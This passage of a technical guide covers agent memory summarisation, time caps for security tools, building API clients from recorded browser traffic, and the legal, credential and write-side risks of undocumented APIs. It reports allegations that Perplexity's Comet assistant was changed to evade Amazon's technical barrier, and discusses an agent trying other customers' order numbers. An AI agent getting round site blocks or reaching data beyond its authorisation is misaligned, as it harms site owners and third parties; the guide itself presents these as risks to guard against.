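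A searchable archive helps much more on some tasks than on others. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) combined summaries with GrepMem, a plain-text log of everything the agent had seen and a tool for searching it. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to use each of several memory methods. With GrepMem, the model correctly answered 97% of questions about exact values and 95% of questions about log entries. With summaries alone, or with placeholders for old tool output, it never exceeded 21%. GrepMem used 19% more tokens than summaries alone on these tasks. On questions about recorded agent runs, many of them about causes or changes of state, GrepMem used 2.3 times as many tokens for a gain of less than one percentage point.

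Salle and colleagues, however, found that with larger models on long research and programming tasks, saving the full history to a file did no better than an ordinary summary, and one model's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They attribute this to the agent's progress already being on disk, in the code it was writing. The case for evidence files is stronger in security work, because port scan results aren't on disk unless the tool saves them, and testers often need an exact address or version number.

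Using a cheaper model to write the summaries saves money but can make the agent perform worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, though Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before.

Short jobs may not need sub-agents. Three of the top six systems in Peng and colleagues' comparison effectively used a single agent, while several multi-agent systems lost information when passing messages between roles. A developer can estimate the number of phases and split the work only if one agent can't comfortably handle the whole run.

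### What repeated summarising loses

No summary can be safe for every later question. *KVMem* (2026) points out that a summary is shorter than its source, so two different histories can produce the same summary. One scan might find an unusual service on port 8443 and another might not, yet both could be summarized as "ordinary web server, nothing notable". If the port matters later, the agent cannot tell from the summary whether the scan found the service.

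The loss can be large even in one step. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduce 2,000 facts about drugs to a summary about one thirty-seventh as long. The model could then answer only 40% of questions about the original facts. For the rest, it replied that it did not have the information, and it invented nothing. Noumi and colleagues' 1,500-token summaries are about one nineteenth as long as their source, so they must also leave out a lot if the source is dense.

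With one sub-agent per phase, each summary comes directly from the evidence. When a phase is too big for one window, each part has to pass a summary to the next, and losses of detail begin to compound. Suppose an agent reviews a 400,000-token repository with a 200,000-token window. Noumi and colleagues fill only about half the window, to leave room for tool output and reasoning. Of that half, about 86,000 tokens remain for source code after the prefix and the earlier summary, so the review takes five batches.

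If each hand-over keeps a fraction λ of the facts it receives, then λ^(m−1) of the first batch's facts remain in batch m. With λ = 0.85, 100 facts from the first batch shrink to 85 in the second, then 72, 61 and 52 in the next three. Suppose one of those facts is that a function in the first batch does not check its input. If code in the fifth batch passes a visitor's text to that function, there is only about an even chance that the agent still has the fact it needs to recognize the danger.

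The value 0.85 is an assumption, and measured losses can be worse. Zahn and Chana placed 20 project rules in a long simulated conversation and had the model summarise it repeatedly. On average, 91% of the rules survived the first round, 62% the second and 46% the third. With λ = 0.85, the prediction for the third round would be 61%. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), 62.0% of general knowledge remained after three rounds, but only 31.5% of facts about particular events, which are closer to what a security test records. Mistakes can also compound, because an error in one summary influences the next (*What to Keep, What to Forget*, 2026).

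An agent can avoid much of this loss by writing each summary from the original record instead of the previous summary. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested the idea in 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. For four of the six models, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four rounds.

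Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record of earlier rounds, but kept the same length limit. For the two strongest models, this recovered 70% and 82% of the loss on the ten games where each model had lost the most. Asking for a structured list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open made no real difference. A fixed format lets code check a summary and find its evidence, but it does not help an agent recognise a pattern whose pieces have been lost. The games were artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to security work. In the repository example, the agent could still prepare for the fifth batch from the saved records of the first four, and the orchestrator could copy any essential facts unchanged.

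### When to stop a slow tool

Some security tools keep searching for as long as they are allowed. One scan by Noumi and colleagues normally finished within an hour but once took six, because a tool had no time limit for investigating a single parameter. Such tools have heavy-tailed run times, meaning that most runs finish quickly but a few take far longer.

Noumi and colleagues model the run time X with a Pareto distribution. The probability that a run is still going after time x is (xₘ / x)^α, where xₘ is the shortest possible run and α describes the tail. A smaller α means more very long runs, and if α is 1 or less, the average run time without a cap is infinite. The best cap is:

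β* = αv / c

Here β* is the time at which to stop the tool, v is the value of a completed run and c is the cost of each minute of running. If a run is still going after β minutes, its chance of finishing in the next minute is roughly α / β. Waiting is worthwhile while that chance times v exceeds c, which holds until β reaches β* = αv / c.

Suppose a tool tests for SQL injection, a flaw that lets a visitor's input alter a database query. If a completed test is worth 60 minutes of running time, v / c is 60 minutes, and with α at 0.5 the cap is 0.5 × 60 = 30 minutes. Noumi and colleagues set the same limit for this kind of tool. If the shortest run takes two minutes, about 74% of runs finish within the cap, and the average call takes 13.5 minutes. A 60-minute cap would let 82% finish. The additional completed runs would be worth about 4.5 minutes per call, but the average call would take 6.4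 minutes longer.

A developer has to estimate α from the tool's logs. If 45% of runs are still going after 10 minutes and 22% after 40 minutes, then quadrupling the time halves the share, and α is about 0.5. When α is uncertain, Noumi and colleagues consider it safer to set the cap too long than too short. In the example, the best cap is 30 minutes, and caps of 15 and 60 minutes are equally bad. If α is below 0.5, however, doubling the best cap does more harm than halving it. The formula also assigns no value to an unfinished run, so its cap can be too short for a tool that saves useful results as it goes.

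A cap on each call does not limit the whole run, since ten 30-minute calls can take five hours. Noumi and colleagues' platform also limits tool time to 60 minutes per session and the main agent to 50 turns. Code outside the model enforces all these limits. They recommend holding back 5% to 10% of the session's budget so that the agent can still write its report. If a cap cuts short a class of test, the report should mark that class "bounded by time", because an unfinished test that found nothing does not show that the flaw is absent.

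## Turning recorded web traffic into a working API client

An agent that drives a browser has to reread the page after almost every click, which adds to the cost of the run. If the agent needs to run the same search a hundred times, a developer can record the search once, find the request that fetches the data, and write an API client that sends this request directly. The agent then calls the client as a tool. The procedure below assumes that the reader owns the site or has permission to test it.

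### Recording a session

A HAR (HTTP Archive) file is a JSON record of the requests a browser sent and the replies it received, with their headers and times. Nous Research's *Har Derived Api Client* is a set of instructions and scripts for the company's Hermes agent. Following them, the agent uses a site once through Playwright, a library for controlling a browser from code, and saves the traffic as a HAR file. The file must include the reply bodies because the developer will infer the data format from them.

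Timing causes many failed recordings. A search box often waits for the user to stop typing before sending a request, so the script pauses for three seconds after entering the text and waits again before closing the file. If a scripted click fails, the script stops without writing a file, so a missing file suggests a fault in the script rather than a site without an API.

One recorded session is rarely enough, so a developer should record several and change one thing at a time, such as the search term, the page of results or a filter. A HAR file can contain working login credentials, so it needs the same protection as a password.

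### Discarding advertising and static files

Most recorded web traffic is irrelevant to an API client. In *Software Testing at the Network Layer*, Mughal, Bilal and Fatima (2026) recorded traffic from 18 popular websites, visiting two pages on each site three times. A page load produced 475 requests on average, of which 49 were API calls. The rest were mostly images, scripts, style sheets, advertising and tracking.

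Mughal and colleagues count a request as an API call if it passes any one of five tests:

- The reply is in JSON or GraphQL format.
- The request asks for JSON.
- The request sends JSON.
- The request has a header that page scripts often add (`X-Requested-With`).
- The path contains a typical marker such as `/api/` or `/graphql`.

Ordinary code can apply these tests before anything reaches the model, which keeps hundreds of useless entries out of the context window. Some tracking calls also use JSON and pass the tests, so the developer still has to check which domains remain.

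Discarding every request to another domain could remove requests the client needs, because a site's API may have its own domain. On one developer-tools site, 94.3% of requests went to other domains, largely because the site delivered its content from a separate one.

The recordings also varied between visits. One page made 421 requests on one visit and 1,123 on another, probably because of advertising auctions. A developer comparing two recordings should therefore match requests by method and path, not by position in the file.

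Two of the 18 sites made no API calls, because their servers put the data into the page's HTML. Such a page has no data request to copy, so a program has to extract the data from the HTML.

### Grouping requests into endpoints

An endpoint is a method and a path pattern that together do one job. `GET /items/123` and `GET /items/456` both fetch an item, so they belong to one endpoint, `GET /items/{id}`. Nous Research's script replaces numbers and standard long identifiers in paths with `{id}`. Sites that use GraphQL, a query language for APIs, usually send every query to the same path and put the operation in the body, so the developer has to group those requests by operation instead.

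Grouping gets harder when a log contains traffic from several applications. `/account/info/get` and `/accounting/info/gen` look alike, but the first could belong to a user-account service and the second to a finance service. *APISENSOR* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for such logs.

APISENSOR first removes static files and other non-API traffic, then strips the domain and query string from each remaining address. Next it splits the paths into segments and puts a wildcard in place of any segment that takes many different values, so the two item requests above both become `/items/*`. Finally, it compares the requests under each pattern by features such as the number of query parameters and the size and nesting of the body. If they fall into distinct groups, it treats each group as a separate endpoint.

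Yang and colleagues tested it on more than 10,000 requests from six open-source web applications with 199 known endpoints. When they analysed each application separately, average precision (the share of reported endpoints that were real) was 95.9% and average recall (the share of real endpoints that the system found) was 94.4%. They claim the best combined score on all six applications, but in their results simpler methods scored higher on two of them, Train-Ticket and HumHub.

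The advantage is clearer on mixed traffic. The combined score (F1) was 91.1% for APISENSOR and 81.9% for the best alternative. After Yang and colleagues added irrelevant requests to the log, the scores were 90.5% and 71.3%. They also removed one component at a time from the system, again on mixed traffic:

| Version of APISENSOR | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.3% | 86.4% |
| Without filtering and path clean-up | 32.6% | 82.3% |
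| Without path patterns | 92.1% | 17.7% |
| Without graph-based grouping by behaviour | 98.6% | 70.2% |

The first two steps are the simplest and matter most. A developer with a recording of one site can probably get most of the benefit from a good filter and path patterns.

APISENSOR can also find gaps in official documentation. In Dify, a platform for building language-model applications, it found working endpoints that the API reference omitted, including one for managing an application's API keys. A Dify maintainer confirmed that the reference was out of date. But APISENSOR produces only a list of endpoints, so the developer still has to work out what input each one takes and what it returns.

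### Fixed values, variable values and dependencies

The next step is to compare the parameters of all recorded requests to one endpoint. A value that changes with what the user typed or selected becomes an argument of the client. A value that never changes may be a constant or an option that nobody changed during the recording.

Values that change without any action by the user often come from an earlier reply. To trace such a value, a script searches everything the browser received before the request, including reply bodies, headers, cookies and the HTML of the page. Suppose a request contains `token=9f3ac27e`, and the reply to an earlier `/session/start` request contains the same string. The client should request `/session/start` first, read the token from the reply and insert it in the later request. If it reuses the recorded token, it will work only until that token expires.

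A match on a long random string is strong evidence that a value came from that reply, but a value such as `20` can appear in dozens of replies by chance. A second recording helps because the true source changes together with the value that depends on it. The search may also miss a value that the page encoded before sending. Code should do the matching, since models can miscopy long strings.

If no earlier reply contains the value, a script on the page probably generated it. It may be the current time, a random request number, or a signature that the site's owner uses to reject other software. If it is such a signature, the developer should stop and ask the owner for supported access.

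When an API splits results into pages, known as pagination, the second request usually contains a page number such as 2, a number of results to skip such as 20, or a cursor, which is a marker copied from the first reply. The developer should also record the last page, because it shows how the server signals the end of the results.

### A catalogue search from two recorded requests

Suppose a developer owns an online shop and wants an agent to search its catalogue. The developer opens the shop's lighting page, searches for "lamp" and goes to the second page of results. After filtering, two requests remain, shown here with shortened replies.

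```text
GET /api/catalogue/search?q=lamp&dept=14&size=20

200 OK
{"total": 33,
 "items": [{"id": "L-207", "name": "Desk lamp", "price": 2450}, ...],
 "next": "r7Kd2"}
```

```text
GET /api/catalogue/search?q=lamp&dept=14&size=20&after=r7Kd2

200 OK
{"total": 33,
 "items": [{"id": "L-388", "name": "Brass lamp", "price": null}, ...],
 "next": null}
```

The developer draws these first conclusions:

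| Parameter | First request | Second request | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `q` | `lamp` | `lamp` | The search word, because the developer typed it |
| `dept` | `14` | `14` | A constant |
| `size` | `20` | `20` | The page size; leave it at 20 |
| `after` | absent | `r7Kd2` | A cursor from `next` in the previous reply |

The replies show the data types. The page lists the desk lamp at £24.50, so `price` is in pence. The brass lamp has no listed price, so `price` can also be `null`, which the first reply alone would not have shown. The two replies contain 20 and 13 items, matching the total of 33, and `next` is `null` on the last page.

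The developer writes a client that always sends `dept=14`, and it returns the same 33 lamps as the recording. The developer then searches for "kettle", which was not in the recording. The client returns no results, although a search from the shop's home page finds nine kettles. The client raises no error because the server returns status 200 and a correctly formed reply with a total of zero.

The conclusion about `dept` was wrong. Department 14 is lighting, and the page added the number because the developer started the search in that department. A third recording, started from the home page, has no `dept` parameter. Without the parameter, the client finds all nine kettles, and it finds 41 lamps instead of 33 because the furniture department also sells lamps. Replaying the recorded search could not have exposed the mistake, because the faulty client reproduced the recording exactly.

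In the corrected Python client, the department is optional:

```python
from dataclasses import dataclass
import requests

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Item:
    id: str
    name: str
    price_pence: int | None

def parse_item(raw: dict) -> Item:
    price = raw["price"]
    if price is not None and type(price) is not int:
        raise ValueError(f"unexpected price: {price!r}")
    return Item(raw["id"], raw["name"], price)

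def search_catalogue(base: str, query: str,
                     dept: int | None = None) -> list[Item]:
    items: list[Item] = []
    params = {"q": query, "size": 20}
    if dept is not None:
        params["dept"] = dept
    for _ in range(50):  # a faulty cursor cannot loop for ever
        reply = requests.get(f"{base}/api/catalogue/search",
                             params=params, timeout=15)
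        reply.raise_for_status()
        body = reply.json()
        items += [parse_item(raw) for raw in body["items"]]
        if body["next"] is None:
            if len(items) != body["total"]:
                raise ValueError(f"got {len(items)} of {body['total']}")
            return items
        params["after"] = body["next"]
    raise ValueError("more than 50 pages")
```

The function stops with an error if a field disappears, a price is no longer a whole number, or the item count differs from the stated total. The last check can also fail when someone adds a product during the search, so the caller should retry once before reporting a fault.

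Further tests should cover a word with no matches, a word with an accent or an ampersand, a search that returns exactly 20 results and one that returns more than two pages. For each, the developer compares the client's output with what the browser shows.

### WALT's demonstrate, generate and validate loop

WALT, a research system from Salesforce, automates much of this work, although its tools still run in a browser. Prabhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *WALT*, begin by having a browser agent explore a site and propose useful tools, such as searching listings or posting a comment. WALT then builds each tool in a loop:

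1. **Demonstrate.** The browser agent carries out the task, and WALT records its actions and the page elements it used.
2. **Generate.** A second agent turns the recording into a script with a schema for its inputs. Where it can, it replaces a series of clicks with one web address. A search for kayaks in the boats category, sorted by price, can then take one step instead of eight or more. If part of a page changes too much for a fixed script, the tool can leave that step to a model.
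3. **Validate.** A browser agent runs the finished tool on test inputs. If a run fails, the second agent receives the error and the loop starts again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

WALT produced more than 50 tools. Most passed validation on the first attempt, and a few needed as many as four. The validation has a weakness because, according to the published algorithm, the test inputs come from the same demonstration as the tool. If every demonstrated search took place in the lighting department, a tool that always sent `dept=14` could pass. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that a schema may miss rare parameter values.

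In October 2025, WALT completed 50.1% of the 812 tasks in WebArena and 52.9% of the 910 tasks in VisualWebArena. Both benchmarks run imitations of common kinds of websites, such as shops and forums, and VisualWebArena also requires agents to interpret images. The best earlier systems in the comparison scored 40.4% on WebArena and 50.2% on VisualWebArena, while people scored 78.2% and 88.7%.

Those totals combine the effects of the model, the tools, a better page reader and an independent check of the result. A separate test on VisualWebArena's 234 classified-advertisement tasks isolates the tools' effect. With GPT-5-mini, they raised the success rate from 57.5% to 61.5% and cut the average number of steps from 8.9 to 6.5. The gain in success is only about nine tasks, so chance could account for some of it. Two other models also improved slightly and needed fewer steps, so the reduction in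 steps is the firmer result. The step counts exclude the work of building the tools.

Other systems have since passed WALT's 2025 scores. The highest score in Steel.dev's *WebArena* ranking of 27 May 2026 was 74.3%, close to the human figure. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives 73.6%, but it used a corrected evaluation, so its score is not directly comparable with WALT's. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) beat WALT on WebArena without a strong proprietary model, reaching 56.3% with small open models and a map of each site that the system had built in advance.

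Scores on VisualWebArena have risen less. *PANDO* (2026) reports 58.3%, about 30 points below human performance. It also reports only 45.2% for WALT with Claude Sonnet 4 instead of GPT-5, so part of WALT's original score may have come from GPT-5. On the newer and more varied *WebArena-Pro* (2026), the best agents complete 62.3% of tasks.

### How many calls repay the cost of discovery

WALT mostly shortens what happens in the browser, while Unbrowse calls a site's internal endpoints directly. Unbrowse records traffic while agents browse, extracts the endpoints and publishes their descriptions in a shared index, so other agents don't have to rediscover them. An agent checks its own cache first, then the index, and opens a browser only if both fail.

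Tham, Garcia and Hahn (2026), in *Internal APIs Are All You Need*, compared Unbrowse with Playwright scripts on 94 domains. Once Unbrowse had cached the endpoint, a task took 950 milliseconds on average, compared with 3,404 for Playwright. The medians were 630 and 3,402 milliseconds.

Discovering an endpoint takes much longer. On 20 other domains that Unbrowse had not seen before, the first call took 12,400 milliseconds on average, including the time to launch a browser, record the traffic and publish the result. The number of repeat calls needed to recover this cost is the extra time for discovery divided by the time saved on each later call:

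(12,400 − 3,404) / (3,404 − 950) = 8,996 / 2,454 ≈ 3.7

Discovery therefore starts to save time overall at the fourth repeat call, which agrees with the paper's estimate of three to five uses. The number of calls needed depends on the site. With the median times, including a first call of 8,200 milliseconds, two repeat calls are enough. With a first call of 22,000 milliseconds, the 90th percentile, it takes eight. These figures count only running time, not the work of testing the client and repairing it when the site changes, so a careful developer needs more repeat calls than this to save time.

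Lead author Lewis Tham works for Unbrowse AI, whose system charges fees to search the index and install endpoint descriptions from it. The other two authors are at the National University of Singapore. The test also favoured sites where the method works, because all 94 domains were already in the index and the authors excluded tasks where the two methods could not produce equivalent answers. They made all measurements on one computer in Singapore.

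However, the comparison may understate the benefit in one respect. The browser side ran fixed scripts that specified which part of the page to read, whereas a language-model agent would have needed extra time to choose each action.

Every task involved only retrieving information, such as a price or a list of headlines. The results therefore don't show how reliably Unbrowse can place an order or change a record, where a wrong parameter could do lasting harm.

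### Unrecorded paths, format changes and empty replies

A client can handle only what its author saw or thought to test. Yang and colleagues point out that a recording misses endpoints that appear only under rare conditions, deep inside a site or for certain kinds of user. A recording can also miss some of the replies a known endpoint gives. In the shop example, nobody recorded what the server returns for a withdrawn product or when the client sends requests too quickly. A site's owner can look for such cases in the server's code. A tester without the code can record sessions under several authorised accounts and should describe the client as covering only what those sessions recorded.

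The owner of an undocumented API can change it without telling anyone. Some changes, such as removing a field, cause obvious errors. To catch these early, Unbrowse repeats read-only requests every six hours, compares the structure of each reply with the stored version, and flags missing fields and changed types. At the time of the paper, it counted consecutive failures but did not yet retire failing endpoints automatically.

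A structural check doesn't detect a change in what a value means. If the shop starts to report prices without tax, `price` is still a whole number and every check in `search_catalogue` passes. To catch this, the developer can run a few test searches with known answers every day, such as a search for a permanent test product priced at £10.00. Nous Research recommends making a new recording when a test fails instead of editing addresses by hand, since other parts of the request may have changed too.

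Empty replies are the easiest failure to overlook, because an empty list is often a correct answer. A wrong parameter can produce one, as in the kettle search, and so can an expired login if the server returns an empty list to logged-out users. Before an agent reports that nothing exists, the client should repeat a search known to return results. If that search also comes back empty, the client or the login has probably failed. If it returns results, the original answer is more credible but still not certain, since the lamp search worked while the kettle search did not. For an important result, the agent should check in the browser that nothing exists.

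### When a browser or an official API is better

If a site's owner offers an official API that covers the task, a developer should normally use it, because the owner documents its parameters and errors and usually announces changes. Official APIs often require registration and limit the number of requests, but the developer can learn from those limits how much traffic the owner accepts. If the API lacks a function that the site's pages have, the developer can ask the owner to add it or use the browser for that part.

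A browser is better for a task that will run only a few times, because the client would save too little work to justify the effort of finding the API's endpoints. It is also simpler when a person must complete part of the login, when the answer depends on how something looks, or when page scripts generate values that the client cannot get from a reply. Unbrowse found no usable endpoint on two of its 20 new domains and extracted the data from the page instead.

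Direct calls save less time on protected sites. Tham and colleagues measured a median speed-up of 6.8-fold on unprotected sites but only 2.1-fold on heavily protected ones. They did not test sites that block all traffic from outside a browser. A developer whose client meets such a block should ask the owner for access instead of disguising the client as a browser.

An API client is most useful for frequent, read-only requests to a site whose owner has agreed to them. Even then, the browser version of the task is worth keeping as a fallback and as an independent source of correct answers for the tests.

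## Permission, credentials and side effects with undocumented APIs

A web server answers any request that passes its checks, and those checks may be incomplete. A request can therefore succeed with status 200 even if nobody with the authority to permit it has done so.

### Whose data, and whose function

Suppose the online shop from the catalogue example also has customer accounts, and a recorded session includes `GET /api/orders/8812`. A client built from that recording can replace 8812 with any number, and the server may respond. The developer's permission to send the request depends on the data requested.

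| What the request reaches | Example | Whose permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | A price that any visitor can see | The owner's, so far as its terms restrict automated use |
| The user's own account | Order 8812, which the user placed | The user's, and the owner's if its terms restrict agents |
| Another person's data | Order 8813, which a stranger placed | The owner's, as part of an authorised test |
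| A restricted function | A refund that only staff pages offer | The owner's, for that function specifically |

If changing the order number in a request returns another customer's order, the server has failed to check whether the requester is allowed to see it. In *How to use undocumented web APIs*, Evans warns developers that anyone can open a browser's network panel and change the parameters a page sends. An authorised tester can demonstrate the flaw without involving real customers' data by checking whether one test account can read another's order. When using other people's undocumented APIs, Evans takes only personal or public data and does not look for vulnerabilities. An agent needs these limits in advance, because trying the next order number is an obvious step for a model asked to collect orders.

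If the agent meets a bot check, a test meant to distinguish people from software, the developer should stop it and ask the owner, as with a request signature. The same applies if the server refuses a request with status 401 or 403, or with 429 because requests arrive too fast. A refusal may have a harmless cause, such as an expired login, but the developer should confirm that rather than let the agent experiment.

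### US law after Van Buren and hiQ

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Offenders face up to ten years in prison, and anyone who suffers damage or loss can sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (Barrett, 2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of a Georgia police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database in return for about $5,000. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work.

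The Court held that he had not violated the Act, because the database was open to him whatever his motive. In Barrett's illustration, a person who may open Folder Y but not Folder X violates the Act by taking information from Folder X, but not by taking information from Folder Y for a forbidden purpose. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry".

Barrett's opinion for the Court left open whether only technical limits count as gates, as the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* notes. EFF, a digital-rights group, reads most of the opinion as pointing towards technical limits, such as a password. The status of order 8813 is therefore unclear, because the owner never meant to give other customers access to it, but the server's code doesn't block them.

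In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a company kept copying public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found that this probably did not breach the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) (Proskauer, *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court’s Van Buren Decision*). The ruling covers only public information, so copying data from behind a login could still break the law (Farella Braun + Martel, *hiQ’s Groundbreaking Injunction Against LinkedIn Reaffirmed*).

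hiQ lost in the end on different grounds. In November 2022 the district court held that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and a month later hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. A developer can therefore be safe from a hacking claim and still lose a contract claim over the same requests.

On 19 May 2022 the US Department of Justice gave security researchers some further protection by telling federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must act solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. The department also said it would not prosecute people merely for breaking a public website's terms of service. However, it treats access as unauthorised once the owner has expressly withdrawn permission, for example in a cease-and-desist letter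 that the recipient has understood. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or site owners who sue, and it offers little protection to a developer who only wants a faster way to read prices.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most relevant case for agents is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). The complaint also alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier that August and that, within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet designed to evade it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

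On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The judge reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that its customers' permission did not change this, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold within days and cancelled it on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

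The appeals court concluded that the users were the ones accessing Amazon, through their own computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court calling the assistant "a tool, not a person". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals. They limited the ruling to the meaning of access under the CFAA and to the facts before them, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

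The court also left in place its 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. It had found that Power Ventures violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had consented. Because the August ruling depended on users connecting from their own computers, it may not protect an agent that logs in from its developer's server.

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, and the appeals court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. It had also just blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate the terms its customers have accepted. Constantin (2026) points out in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rest on contract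 law rather than hacking law. The appeals court has not ruled on that argument, so a developer whose agent uses a customer account still has to read the site's terms.

### What owners and users each argue

Site owners argue that they run the servers and deal with the consequences when an agent goes wrong. Amazon argued in its rehearing petition, quoted by MLex (2026), that owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences". It wants agents to identify themselves and accept a refusal, as it thinks food-delivery apps should do with restaurants. It objects that Muse does neither and appears to store customers' credentials. Small sites have a more basic worry because, as Evans notes, a single script can send more requests than they can handle.

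Users and their supporters argue that people may choose the software they use to reach their own accounts. Journalists and researchers often study platforms with tools that work through volunteers' accounts, and the Knight First Amendment Institute told the court that Amazon's reading of the law would threaten that work. According to MediaPost, Judge Milan Smith wrote in the August opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman adds that if sites add more contractual barriers, people could accidentally incur legal liability during ordinary browsing. He accepts that site owners need some power to exclude attackers, but expects them to claim more than they need.

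Much of the dispute is about whether agents should identify themselves. If they do, a service's owner can block harmful programs, but can also use the same information to block competitors.

### The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act

British law gives less weight to whether a technical barrier blocks access. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function in order to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control that kind of access or has consent from someone who is.

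The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied this test in 1999 in *ex parte Allison*. An American Express employee could open any customer's account on the company's system but had permission to use only the accounts assigned to her. The Lords held that her access to the others was unauthorised, even though the system allowed it. On that reasoning, a tester who knowingly opens a stranger's order cannot claim authorisation just because the server returned it. Parliament also passed the Act without a defence for good-faith security research, so written permission matters even more in the UK.

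### What a HAR file gives away

The credentials in a HAR file can be enough to take over an account. In 2023 an intruder exploited this at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. Okta's support staff often asked customers to upload HAR files to help diagnose faults. According to Okta's account of the breach, the intruder had access to files from 134 customers between 28 September and 17 October. Some were HAR files containing working session tokens, and the intruder used the tokens to hijack the sessions of five customers.

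One of the five, the security company BeyondTrust, reported that the intruder tried to use an administrator's session within 30 minutes of the upload. BeyondTrust's access rules blocked the administration pages, so the intruder used the same cookie to create a new account through Okta's API. The intruder needed no password, and the customers had done only what the support process asked.

Credentials can also appear in several parts of one request. Evans published a recorded contact lookup from Google Hangouts and had to hide the cookie, the `Authorization` header and a key that appeared in both the web address and the request body. Removing only the two headers would have left the key exposed. Since 2024, Chrome has left cookies and `Authorization` headers out of exported HAR files by default, but it doesn't remove credentials from addresses or bodies, and Playwright recordings still include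 the headers.

It is safest to start with a test account that has invented data, no payment card and only the rights the task needs. The developer should log in before the recording begins to keep the password out of the file, though the file will still contain the session cookie.

Ordinary code should then redact the file before the model sees any of it, since text sent to a model provider cannot be taken back. The code replaces each secret with its own placeholder, such as `SECRET_3`, everywhere it occurs, so the model can still see that a value in one reply reappears in a later request. It must also look for encoded copies of secrets and for personal data in replies. Searching the finished file for every known secret is an easy final check, though it will miss any secret that nobody has listed.

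Real credentials belong in a separate store. The model's tool call contains only a placeholder, which the client replaces with the secret when it sends the request, and only if the request is going to the site that issued the secret. Tham and colleagues' Unbrowse similarly keeps credentials in an encrypted store on the user's machine and publishes only descriptions of endpoints. Keeping a password from the model does not limit what the agent can do once it is logged in. Even if Muse can use what people share without seeing it, as Meta says, it can still place an order.

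When the work ends, the developer should revoke the session on the server, replace any keys and delete the recording. Deleting only the recording leaves its credentials valid, and logging out sometimes removes the cookie only from the browser. The developer can check by sending one harmless request with the old cookie, which the server should reject.

### Write requests and retries

A read request returns data, whereas a write request creates, changes or deletes it. Without documentation, the two can be hard to tell apart. Under the HTTP standard, GET requests should not change anything, but a site's programmers may ignore this. In 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, which fetched links before the user clicked them and so deleted data in web applications whose delete buttons were ordinary GET links. Read requests can also use POST. The lookup that Evans recorded only read contacts, but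 it was sent as POST with an extra header that marked it as GET. Unbrowse's automatic tests use only GET, but they could still change data on a badly built site.

A timeout is particularly dangerous because the agent can't tell whether the request succeeded. Suppose an agent sends `POST /api/orders` to buy one lamp. The server creates the order, but the connection fails before the reply arrives. The client reports a timeout, the agent treats it as a failure and tries again, and the customer receives two lamps. Some HTTP libraries can also be set to retry automatically, without the agent's involvement. If the reply is lost for one order in 200, automatic retries will produce about five duplicates in every 1,000 orders.

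Some documented APIs prevent duplicate writes with an idempotency key, a unique value that lets the server recognise a repeated request and return the first result. Adding a key to an undocumented request has no effect unless the server checks for it. The client should turn off automatic retries for writes and return a message such as `Timed out. The order may exist. Do not resend; check list_orders for reference test-0417.` An empty order list does not prove that the request failed, because the server may still be processing it. If the order does not appear after a reasonable wait, a person should decide what to do.

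Other mistakes come from fields whose effects were unclear from the recording. An update may replace the whole record, so a client that sends only a new price could erase the product's description. Leaving out `dept` correctly widened the catalogue search from one department to the whole shop, but leaving it out of a request to delete discontinued products could delete them in every department.

A developer should first test each write on a copy of the site, or on a record created for testing, and compare the data before and after, including neighbouring records. Some effects lie outside the database and can't be undone by restoring the data, such as an email telling a customer that their order was cancelled.

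### The deleted database at Replit

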